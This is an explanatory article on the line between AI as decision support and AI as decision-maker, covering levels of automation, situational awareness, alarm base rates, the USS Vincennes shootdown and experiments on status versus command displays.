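# AI as decision support and AI as decision-maker

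## What a decision consists of and which parts a machine can take over

An AI system used for decision support gathers, analyses or presents information, or recommends an action, and a person decides. An AI system used as a decision-maker determines what happens. Hospitals, airlines, public agencies and armed forces use both kinds, along with many systems that are hard to classify, partly because a "decision" includes several tasks that people and machines can divide in different ways.

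### One patient, four steps

Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls halfway through an operation under general anaesthesia. A monitor sounds an alarm. Software analyses the pressure together with the heart rate, the brain activity and the drugs already in the body, and reports that the anaesthesia is probably too deep and that bleeding is unlikely. It recommends a lower infusion rate for propofol, the drug that keeps the patient unconscious. An infusion pump then delivers the drug at that rate.

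These steps follow the four stages of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000): acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The alarm belongs to the first stage, the diagnosis to the second, the recommended rate to the third and the pump to the last. Real equipment fits these stages less neatly. For example, an alarm already includes some analysis, because somebody chose the pressure at which it sounds.

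Each stage can be automated to any level from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. An operating theatre might have a monitor that runs automatically, software that suggests a tentative diagnosis, an anaesthetist who chooses every dose unaided, and a pump that maintains the rate the anaesthetist enters. Researchers who want a single ranking use the "degree of automation", which increases as automation moves to later stages or higher levels.

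Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help people choose what to automate and how far. Their main criterion was the effect on the performance of the people involved; reliability and the severity of bad outcomes were secondary. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an anaesthetist whose pump sets the dose now has to supervise the pump.

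Anaesthesia also shows how easily a system can move from one stage to the next. The University of California's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Control of Hemodynamics and Anesthesia in Surgery Patients*, a notice from its technology-transfer office, describes a method that analyses data from surgical and intensive-care patients and provides information about the optimal dose. The next sentence refers to "automating this process" so that doctors can attend to other things. MIT News described an algorithm with two linked neural networks, an "actor" that sets the amount of propofol at every moment and a "critic" that trains the actor to earn rewards specified by the programmer, such as for keeping the patient unconscious without using more drug than necessary. Emery Brown, one of the researchers, presented it as an aid that lets anaesthetists watch the patient more closely, although the algorithm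 picks the dose.

Connecting such an algorithm to the pumps creates a closed loop, in which the patient's response to one dose determines the next. Controlling this loop remains hard because patients differ widely in how they respond to the drugs and the surgery itself disturbs the signals. Hosseinirad adds in *Automated multi-variable anesthesia* that classical controllers rely on models of the average population, which limits how well they adapt to individual patients.

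### Knowing the situation and choosing what to do

The first two stages contribute to what psychologists call situational awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer who first formally defined the term in 1988, divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The anaesthetist perceives that the pressure has dropped, understands that the anaesthetic is too deep, and expects the pressure to keep falling unless someone acts.

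Endsley treats situational awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the processes that produce it. This distinction matters when software does the analysis, because a correct diagnosis on a screen adds nothing to the anaesthetist's awareness until they have read it and understood what it means for the patient.

Awareness of a problem also doesn't settle what to do about it. An anaesthetist who knows exactly why the patient's blood pressure is falling still has to weigh cutting the propofol, giving a drug that raises the pressure, and waiting a minute because the surgeon is about to finish. A system can do much of this weighing and still be called decision support. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places military decision support systems on the observe-orient-decide-act loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. The systems turn raw intelligence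 into a coherent picture in the "observe" and "orient" phases, then generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for the "decide" phase. Their work therefore extends well into the third of the four stages.

### The ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for how much a machine takes over from a person comes from deep-sea engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their manipulator arms and sensors. Computers at the time could run such a vehicle alone for short stretches and under restricted conditions, with a person checking in from time to time, so the two engineers needed a way to describe the arrangements between full human control and full automation. People now mostly use the version of the scale that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000.

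| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
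| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Chooses and acts without regard to the person |

At level 4, the software in the operating theatre suggests a change to the pump's rate. At level 5, the pump makes the change once the anaesthetist approves. At level 6, it makes the change unless the anaesthetist objects. If the anaesthetist is busy with the airway and does not answer, the rate therefore stays the same at level 5 but changes at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the pump acts alone.

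Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person hears afterwards, so the scale mixes who chooses the action with who learns about it. It also doesn't specify how long the person has to veto an action at level 6, though having ten seconds is very different from having an hour.

### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents mostly use coarser terms, which describe the person's position relative to the machine's cycle of sensing, choosing and acting. The best-known definitions come from a 2012 report on weapons by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes its definition of a human-in-the-loop weapon, which can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input.

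In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist who must confirm each change of dose is in the loop (roughly level 5). An anaesthetist who watches the pump and can stop it is on the loop (roughly levels 6 and 7). If nobody watches the pump, the human is out of the loop (roughly level 10).

Other bodies define these terms differently. The European Commission's expert group on AI defined human-in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle" and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable, according to Kramer Levin's summary of the group's guidelines, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Being able to intervene is a much weaker condition than having to give the command, so an operator who could stop every dose but need not approve any would be in the loop under the expert group's definition but only on the loop under Human Rights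 Watch's. The guidelines also describe a human "in command", who oversees the system's activity as a whole and can choose not to use it.

The US Department of Defense calls an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and uses the broader term "autonomous weapon system" for both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons, according to *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

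Aviation also classifies humans as within, on or over the loop. A human over the loop watches passively until the automation signals that action is necessary. In *Enough Fluff*, a US Federal Aviation Administration paper, Kaliardos (2022) finds the boundaries between these categories unclear. Pilots already engage the autopilot and take back control when they see fit. This matches "on the loop", but pilots can still take direct control at any time. Alerts that prompt a pilot to act could occur in all three categories.

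DiNapoli grants that the loop image is appealing because it expresses a complicated relationship simply, but is wary of the comfort people take from seeing a human somewhere in it. The 2012 report had already made an exception, counting a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. A person's position on the diagram therefore does not settle whether that person controls anything.

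### Who fixes the action

A more useful line runs through the choice itself. A system is decision support if it leaves the choice of action to a person who could choose otherwise for reasons of their own. It is the decision-maker if it fixes the action, whoever signs. (Statutes and regulators draw the line in their own terms.)

A person could choose otherwise only if they have an alternative they can actually take, the time and authority to take it, and some view of the case that does not come entirely from the machine. A cancel button alone is not enough. Suppose two anaesthetists both press "confirm" on the recommended dose. One has been watching the operation, has just seen the surgeon clamp an artery, and would have refused a dose that did not fit the situation. The other supervises a dozen theatres from a screen that shows only the proposed doses, with a few seconds for each. The software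 supports the first anaesthetist's decision but makes the decision for the second, even though the button, the signature and the level of automation are the same.

Asking who pressed the button can also lead us to credit a machine with a person's decision. In the 1970s an experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let an operator teach a remote arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator recorded commands to grasp the nut, turn it half a circle, pull, and, if the pull met more than a set force, let go and turn again. The arm then ran the whole sequence by itself. Nobody pressed anything between turns, but the arm was carrying out the operator's decision, because the operator had chosen the task, the order of the steps and the force at which the arm should try again. People also programmed the propofol algorithm and chose its goal, but training produced the rule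 that links a patient's signals to a dose, so nobody chose the dose for a particular patient.

The distinction therefore applies to a particular choice and seldom to a whole machine. It also does not correspond to any one of the four stages. Most systems that go from supporting a decision to making it do so at action selection, which is why experimenters have paid special attention to the boundary between analysis and selection. But software that only diagnoses can also determine the action. If it reports that the patient is not bleeding, and the anaesthetist has no other way to check, treatment for bleeding is ruled out before anyone considers it. Level 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few, carries the same risk, because a person can only choose among options they know about.

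A drawback of this distinction is that a buyer or an inspector cannot classify software by examining the product alone, because the same software can be decision support in one hospital and the decision-maker in another. Records of use do not settle the question either. An anaesthetist who has accepted five hundred recommendations in a row may have checked each one and agreed, or may have stopped checking in the first week. Cases in which the machine is wrong and the person has a fair chance of noticing are more informative, because only in those cases would an anaesthetist who checks act differently from one who does not.

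### Objections to the levels

The ten levels have drawn steady criticism, including from their inventor, Sheridan, who remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". The most developed criticism comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that a single scale from human control to computer automation forces designers into an unnecessary trade-off, because any increase in automation appears as a loss of human control.

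Shneiderman's alternative puts human control and automation on separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano and riding a bicycle have low automation and high human control because people want to master them. Clocks and land mines are low on both. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman recommends high levels of both, as in a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer incisions. Too much automation can be deadly, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system that the manual did not describe and that pilots were not trained to override. Too much human control can also be deadly, which is why an interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

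The criticism is right about whole systems but weaker when applied to a single choice. The surgical robot is high on both axes because the surgeon chooses the cut and the robot refines the movement, which is an ordinary division between the third and fourth stages. If they disagreed about where to cut, one would have to overrule the other, and a second axis would not remove that conflict.

The car industry's standard has six levels of driving automation, but Kaliardos counts twenty-four combinations of the elements behind them. Steering, speed control and response to events can each happen in normal or fallback operation, and with or without a check on the surroundings, which makes twelve combinations. Separating decisions from actions doubles that number, and the count still leaves out which of them the human handles. When the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft design,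 its specialists examine potentially hundreds of functions individually instead of using automation categories, which would hide the detail they need.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who study how people and robots work together, object to dividing tasks between person and machine. They argue that a list of who does what leaves out what each party needs from the other, including whether the person can see what the machine is doing, predict its next step and redirect it. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) summarises their method, co-active design, in which designers identify these dependencies before deciding what to automate. Sheridan's group had noticed something similar in the 1970s, when it distinguished trading control, where one party hands a task over, from sharing control, where both work on the same task at once.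 The ten levels describe trading much better than sharing. The critics disagree about the machine's role. Johnson and colleagues think of it as a partner in joint work, while Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates.

Kaber, an industrial engineer, reviewed a 2018 journal issue in which the main parties debated the stages and levels of automation. Wickens kept them but wanted changes, because people's responses do not shift smoothly from one level to the next. Endsley also kept them, as one variable in a larger model that also covers the interface and how people interact with the automation. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies automation, thought they were useful in design only for classifying systems. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe what people and machines each do but not what each is able to do. This is similar to the difference between approving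 a dose and being able to refuse it.

Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so a level of automation is a weak basis for predicting performance in a real control room. A level also does not identify who is responsible for the outcome, a criticism that Kaber acknowledges in the lead paper of the 2018 issue, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

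The stages and levels are still useful, but only for describing one function at a time. "The pump changes the propofol rate unless the anaesthetist vetoes within thirty seconds" is precise, and the stages and levels make it easy to compare with other arrangements. Saying that a whole operating theatre "is at level 6" means very little. Even the precise description leaves open whether thirty seconds is long enough for this anaesthetist, with these signals on the screen, to find a reason to veto.

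## How AI can improve situational awareness

An anaesthetist with thirty seconds to veto a dose needs to know enough about the patient to spot a reason to veto it. AI can add to that knowledge without recommending anything. It can filter data, combine it, point out what is unusual, summarise it in words or estimate what will happen next. Each function mostly supports one of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting), and each fails in a different way.

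### Filtering and fusing

A filter selects which items to display when there are more than a person can watch. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) gives the example of a cockpit display of nearby aircraft. The simplest version shows all of them, while a more automated version shows only the one most likely to be a threat. This mainly helps perception, because the pilot finds the dangerous aircraft without searching for it. But if the software picks the wrong aircraft, the pilot sees only a harmless one, and nothing on the screen indicates that another is on a collision course.

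Fusion combines reports about the same object from several sources, such as radar returns, radio signals and video. The operator sees one symbol on a map, with a position, a speed and often an identity. The US military's Maven system does this with intelligence about possible targets. Ukraine's Avengers platform pools drone footage and can identify 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues.

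Fusion, which combines data from several sources, mostly helps the operator understand the situation by showing that a radar blip, a signal and a shape in a video are all the same truck. It fails when the software attaches a report to the wrong object or counts one truck filmed by two drones as two. Showing the truck as a single symbol also hides disagreement between sources, so the operator may never learn that the radar and the camera placed it two kilometres apart.

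### Detecting anomalies and checking false alarms

An anomaly detector aids perception by alerting people when it finds something unusual. California's firefighters use one that locates new wildfires from camera footage, according to WSOC TV's *AI technology helps firefighters detect wildfires before 911 calls* (2026). On 11 September 2023, an AI system alerted them to a possible fire near Grass Valley at 5:19 a.m., 42 minutes before the first emergency call. Crews were already there when the call came, and they kept the fire to less than a quarter of an acre, according to University of California San Diego figures in Ya Libnan's *While families sleep, AI helps firefighters spot the first signs of danger* (2026).

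Nobody can know how far that fire would have spread without the alert. One success also doesn't show how often such a system sends people to check on fog or dust. These false alarms matter a great deal when the target event is rare.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector checks 10,000 camera scenes, 1% of which contain a fire. It detects 90% of the fires (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 5% of the scenes without a fire.

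| | Fire | No fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are true. In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of true alerts is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The seller could truthfully advertise the detector as about 95% accurate across all scenes, but a detector that never raised an alert would be about 99% accurate.

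If each alert takes two minutes to check, the operator spends nineteen and a half hours on the 585 alerts, including sixteen and a half hours on false ones. As the operator learns that most alerts are false, it becomes reasonable to check them later or more briefly. An operator who skips half of the alerts at random will catch about 45 fires instead of 90. Only about one in 940 scenes without an alert contains a fire, so the operator also has little reason to keep watching the cameras. If the operator stops watching, nobody will find the ten fires that the detector missed.

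Better sensitivity barely helps, because only 17% of alerts would be true even if the detector caught every fire. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise the share to 48%, but designers often do this by requiring stronger evidence for an alert, which makes the detector miss more fires. The share of true alerts depends just as much on how common fires are. With the original detector, two thirds of alerts would be true in a place where 10% of scenes contained a fire.

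Fusion can also help. If two such detectors had to agree before an alert went out, about 77% of alerts would be true, but they would miss 19 fires instead of 10. These figures assume that the detectors make mistakes independently, but a fog bank that causes a false detection on one camera would probably cause one on the other.

### Summaries and forecasts

Language models can summarize incident logs, messages or production data for an operator, or answer questions about them. This helps the operator understand the situation, because a good summary connects facts that were pages apart. A bad summary may invent something, but omissions are harder to notice. Suppose a bridge is described as open in three reports and as collapsed in a fourth, more recent one. A summary based on the majority would still read well, and only someone who opened the fourth report would find the error.

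The evidence on conversational tools is mixed. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 134 industrial decision-makers used either a language-model assistant or an ordinary dashboard for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. People using the assistant reported less mental workload and finished the easier tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder, and neither tool consistently led to more accurate decisions. The researchers recommend combining the two, so that people can ask a question and still inspect the evidence behind the answer. The assistant may have helped less on harder tasks because people had to compare more facts, which a dashboard shows together but a conversation reveals one reply at a time.

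Summaries did improve decisions in a different task. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports two experiments with 54 people each. Participants compared two options by uncovering facts one at a time, and had to decide when they had seen enough. With an assistant that summarised their notes, they chose more accurately and felt more confident, especially when it was hard to predict whether further searching would be worthwhile. After each summary, the assistant also asked them what their priorities were or what they still needed to know, so the summaries may not explain all of the improvement. The assistant worked only from the participants' own notes, so it couldn't remind them of facts they hadn't written down.

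Forecasting supports the third level of situational awareness. In air traffic control, a conflict detection aid uses the paths of aircraft to estimate whether any two will come too close, and warns the controller if so. Wickens puts the reliability of these aids at 70–80% and says that controllers still do better with them than without them, with a reliability threshold of about 75%. An imperfect forecast can be useful if it shows the controller where to look while there is still time to check. It fails when its assumptions turn out to be wrong, for example because a pilot turns early. CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* lists forecasting tools and AI-enabled cameras among the California fire agency's advances. A forecast of where a fire will spread can also fail if the wind changes.

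### Why information is never neutral

These functions all influence what people do without recommending an action. Suppose a dispatcher has two fire engines and ten alerts. If the software ranks the alerts by the estimated probability of a fire, the engines will probably go to the two clearest columns of smoke. If it ranks them by distance from houses, the engines may go somewhere else, even though both lists are accurate. Colour can have a similar effect, as red highlights did on pilots in one experiment.

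The level of detail in a summary also matters. Quan and Chin's assistant summarized the same sort of notes in two ways, one giving the gist and the other preserving specific details. People who received the detailed version explored more before choosing. Those who received the gist tended to do less unnecessary searching, though this second pattern was only descriptive. Whoever chose the format therefore influenced how much evidence people looked at.

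Showing everything wouldn't solve the problem, because people looking at a crowded screen notice what is large, central or moving, and can miss a small number in a corner even if it matters more. Designers have to emphasise something, so a display should be judged by whether it emphasises what the decision depends on and whether the operator can access the rest.

### Measuring what the operator knows

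Researchers need to test the operator to find out whether a display has improved awareness. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks the operator what is happening, then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation.

A questionnaire in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) tests three levels of situational awareness in nuclear operators dealing with a ruptured steam-generator tube. At one pause, they state the current pressure range in the primary circuit (perception). At another, they say what kind of accident they think has occurred (understanding) and whether the reactor will shut down (projection). In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), participants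 answered 18 yes-or-no questions after each trial, six for each level, drawn at random from a bank of 91. Random selection makes it harder to prepare by memorising a few readings.

Some questions have several correct answers. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for controlling drone fleets, scores these by dividing the number of items in both the operator's answer and the true answer by the number in either. If drones A, B and C are low on battery and the operator names A, B and D, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. An operator therefore would not earn full marks by naming every drone in the fleet.

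*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of fourteen systematic reviews, reports that SAGAT detected a difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies where theory predicted one, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Both figures come from a meta-analysis by Endsley, who developed SAGAT, and rest on the assumption that the predicted differences were real. They are still much higher than the 64% for the main alternative, which is to ask operators questions while they work.

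The reviews disagree about whether freezing a task disturbs the people doing it. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reported two studies in which the questions were not intrusive, and none of eleven later studies in the meta-analysis found that the questions worsened performance or workload. Other reviewers think the freezes may alter awareness. Nobody can freeze a real operation, so most of this evidence comes from simulators.

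Most studies find no significant correlation between operators' ratings of their own awareness and their SAGAT scores, though the ratings are much easier to collect. Endsley's explanation is that the ratings reflect confidence and workload. People can't report a gap they don't know about. A pilot who has missed an aircraft will feel as well informed as one who has seen that the sky is clear. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after things have gone well, even if they were lucky.

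Researchers can use SAGAT to test whether a particular display improves situational awareness. Wickens describes experiments in which 48 people with air traffic control experience handled potential conflicts. Half had a display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes, in addition to the usual view from above. This group scored better on questions about such things as the relative altitude of a particular flight. Better awareness doesn't guarantee better performance, though. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situational awareness and task performance.

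### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and 290 people died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once and combines sensor data with other information. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The data showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told Captain Will Rogers that it was descending towards the ship.

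Several people contributed to the mistake. An operator had picked up a military identification signal and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the shared military and civilian airfield that the airliner had just left, because the equipment kept interrogating the same area until someone moved the setting by hand. A petty officer then repeatedly called out that the aircraft was losing altitude, although the readout at that station would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence, who testified that he "reacted to people," passed this on without checking the readout directly in front of him.

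Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats and had the ship's large screens focused on them. Those screens couldn't show altitude in real time anyway. Just over seven minutes passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire, and the reports of a descent came during roughly the last half minute.

Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer's reports could be explained by "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is already sure that an attack is under way may reject or misread whatever doesn't fit. In Endsley's terms, a wrong understanding (this is an F-14) and a wrong projection (it will attack) had distorted perception of a number on a screen. At least one other US ship nearby interpreted the same information correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, so the data were good enough.

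Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a secondary account, gives a different explanation. It says Rogers asked about the aircraft by a track number that the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet, which really was descending. If so, the error was partly a failure of fusion, because a true report was attached to the wrong aircraft. The airliner's correct altitude was still available on the ship.

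The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct report would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and not answering warnings. Crowe nevertheless recommended changing the displays so that captains could separate crucial information from the rest, with the vital data on the large screen. The crew had plenty of accurate data, but while under fire they had to pick out the one number that contradicted what they believed.

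### When cadets ignored the labels

Information can also fail to influence people. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, Australian Army Journal) tested whether labels on a video feed change decisions to shoot. The 81 participants were cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds, and used a mouse to aim and fire. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

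In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial system that marks and names objects in video. Shooting counted as correct if the person had a weapon; otherwise, holding fire did.

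The labels made no statistically significant difference. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage and made the correct decision 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that these cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report in their longer account that overall accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but that the labels still had no detectable effect.

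The object the person held mattered far more. In the clear version of the cabin scene, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94% with a rifle but 32% with the camera, which had an unusual shape. A correct label might have been especially valuable here, but the published models estimate only the average effect of labels across each series, so they can't show whether a label helped with the camera in particular.

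Cadets were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, even wrong ones, and were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage. Using their confidence to measure situational awareness would therefore have suggested that blurring the video improved it.

Several factors may explain why the labels had so little effect. The researchers had told participants that labels could be wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting them after noticing the first mistake. The cadets also had time to look for themselves, and some found the clips too slow. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer their own eyes to an unfamiliar tool. A simpler explanation is that half the labels across the full set of clips were wrong. Wickens says automation starts to help only at a much higher level of reliability, so ignoring the labels was sensible.

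The null result is also uncertain, particularly for the blurred clips. In one comparison of these clips, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 87% with incorrect labels and 70% with no labels, but with only 27 participants, the researchers couldn't distinguish even that gap from chance. The experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically defer to what a machine shows them. They are much weaker evidence about how people respond to a tool that has been right for months, or about operators who can see the scene only through the software.

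## What changes when the machine recommends an action

The labels on the cadets' video feed named the object in a person's hands, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Software that displayed "hold fire" would have gone beyond analysing information to selecting an action. Researchers have compared these two kinds of help for more than thirty years. They call a display that describes the situation a status display, and one that names an action a command display or a recommendation.

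### Status displays and commands

In an early comparison, *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) asked people to identify aircraft in an air-defence simulation and decide whether to engage them. Some participants saw each aircraft's status, meaning its probable identity, some saw a recommendation to engage or hold fire, and some saw both. When the help was right, either kind improved performance by about the same amount. When it was wrong, people who had only the status information did better than people who had a recommendation.

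Pilots showed a similar pattern a decade later. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches with ice forming on the aircraft. Nine flew without an aid, nine with a status display and nine with a command display. The aid was a "smart icing system", a concept that Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) were then developing. It detects ice by measuring, in real time, how the ice changes the whole aircraft's performance and response. A status display might report ice on the tail and leave the pilot to work out what to do, while a command display might call for a different flap setting.

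Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice, but inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots who had no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with the command display. It was also particularly large when the icing was unfamiliar, probably because the pilots knew too little about the condition to doubt what they saw. Inaccurate status displays misled pilots too, but less badly. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

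Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, also varied how often the aid was right. Eighteen people matched friendly units to enemy targets under time pressure, with an aid that was correct either 80% or 60% of the time. The aid either listed the relevant information or recommended pairings in one of three forms. Reliable help made decisions faster. With the 80% aid, the aid's mistakes reduced accuracy more when it recommended a pairing than when it only supplied information. With the 60% aid, mistakes reduced accuracy in both cases.

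One explanation for these results is that people can easily skip checking a recommendation because an answer is already on the screen. Someone with a status display reasons from the situation to an action, whereas someone checking a recommendation has to work out what situation would justify the action and then whether that matches the actual situation.

### How reliable a recommendation has to be

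These experiments suggest a rough test for choosing between a recommendation and a description. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is right, *g* the extra benefit of a recommendation over a description when it is right, and *h* the extra harm when it is wrong. The recommendation does better on average if *pg* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently, if *p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

Suppose a correct recommendation raises the share of good decisions by 5 percentage points over a correct description, and a wrong recommendation lowers it by 20 points more than a wrong description does. The machine then has to be right more than 80% of the time for recommendations to produce better decisions than descriptions. If correct recommendations add nothing, as in Crocoll and Coury's simulation, an imperfect machine's recommendations can't be justified on accuracy alone and would have to save time to be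 worth using.

The 2007 experiment brings out a complication in the test, which is that the extra harm *h* can change with the aid's reliability. People have less reason to check an aid that is wrong 20% of the time than one that is wrong 40% of the time, so each remaining mistake can do more damage as the machine improves. A designer who measures *h* on an early version can't assume it will stay the same once the aid is more reliable.

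### The out-of-the-loop problem

An aid can also stop working altogether. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies rules taken from specialists) and then made the system fail. People with low situational awareness tended to decide slowly after the failure. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and thought the lost awareness most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing. A navigator who watches a machine pick the route can follow every turn without looking at the alternatives or remembering why they were worse, which a navigator has to do when picking the route.

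In later slides on the subject, Endsley divides the problem into detecting that the system has failed and working out what state everything is in. An alarm can help a person detect the failure but does little to help them work out the state, which takes time they would not have needed if they had been choosing the actions.

This leads to a general prediction that more automation should improve performance while everything works, but make things worse when the automation fails. The prediction is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). They describe the test in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

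Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis worked with ranks. Within each experiment it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂))

*N* is the number of pairs of conditions. *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition did better, and *D* is the number in which it did worse. *T*₁ is the number of pairs tied on automation, and *T*₂ is the number tied on performance. If an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and performance is best at the highest degree and equal at the other two, then τ = 2 / √(3 × 2), or about +.82.

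| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −.29 |

All three averages fit the lumberjack effect. The benefit to routine performance is the best established (p = .0005), while the loss of situational awareness only just reached significance on a one-tailed test (p = .049). Of the eleven experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The correlations measure how consistently performance rises or falls with automation, not by how much, so an experiment with only two conditions scores +1 or −1 whenever their results differ significantly, even if the difference is tiny.

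### The boundary between analysis and action selection

The meta-analysis became influential largely because of a follow-up calculation on six experiments in which lower degrees of automation only gathered or analysed information, while higher ones also helped select an action. The reported average correlation between degree of automation and performance was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. (The six published values for routine performance average about +.74, but the conclusion is the same.) The gap between the two figures was much wider than in the full set, which suggested that the main danger arises when automation moves from analysing information to helping select an action. The proposed explanation was that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and that they lose this benefit once the machine chooses for them.

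However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −1 (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) and −.82 (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which together produce the −.90. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also wrote the meta-analysis with two others. The other seven experiments on breakdowns average only −.17. The difference could mean that the boundary matters a great deal, or that these two experiments were unusual for some other reason. Endsley and Kiris's experiment, which was not one of the six, had a correlation of −.84, so steep declines also occur in studies that weren't classed as crossing the boundary.

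The −.90 result therefore can't support a general rule about action selection. It is striking, but it comes from an unplanned analysis of two related experiments. The routine benefit of +.68 has a broader basis, since all six experiments measured it.

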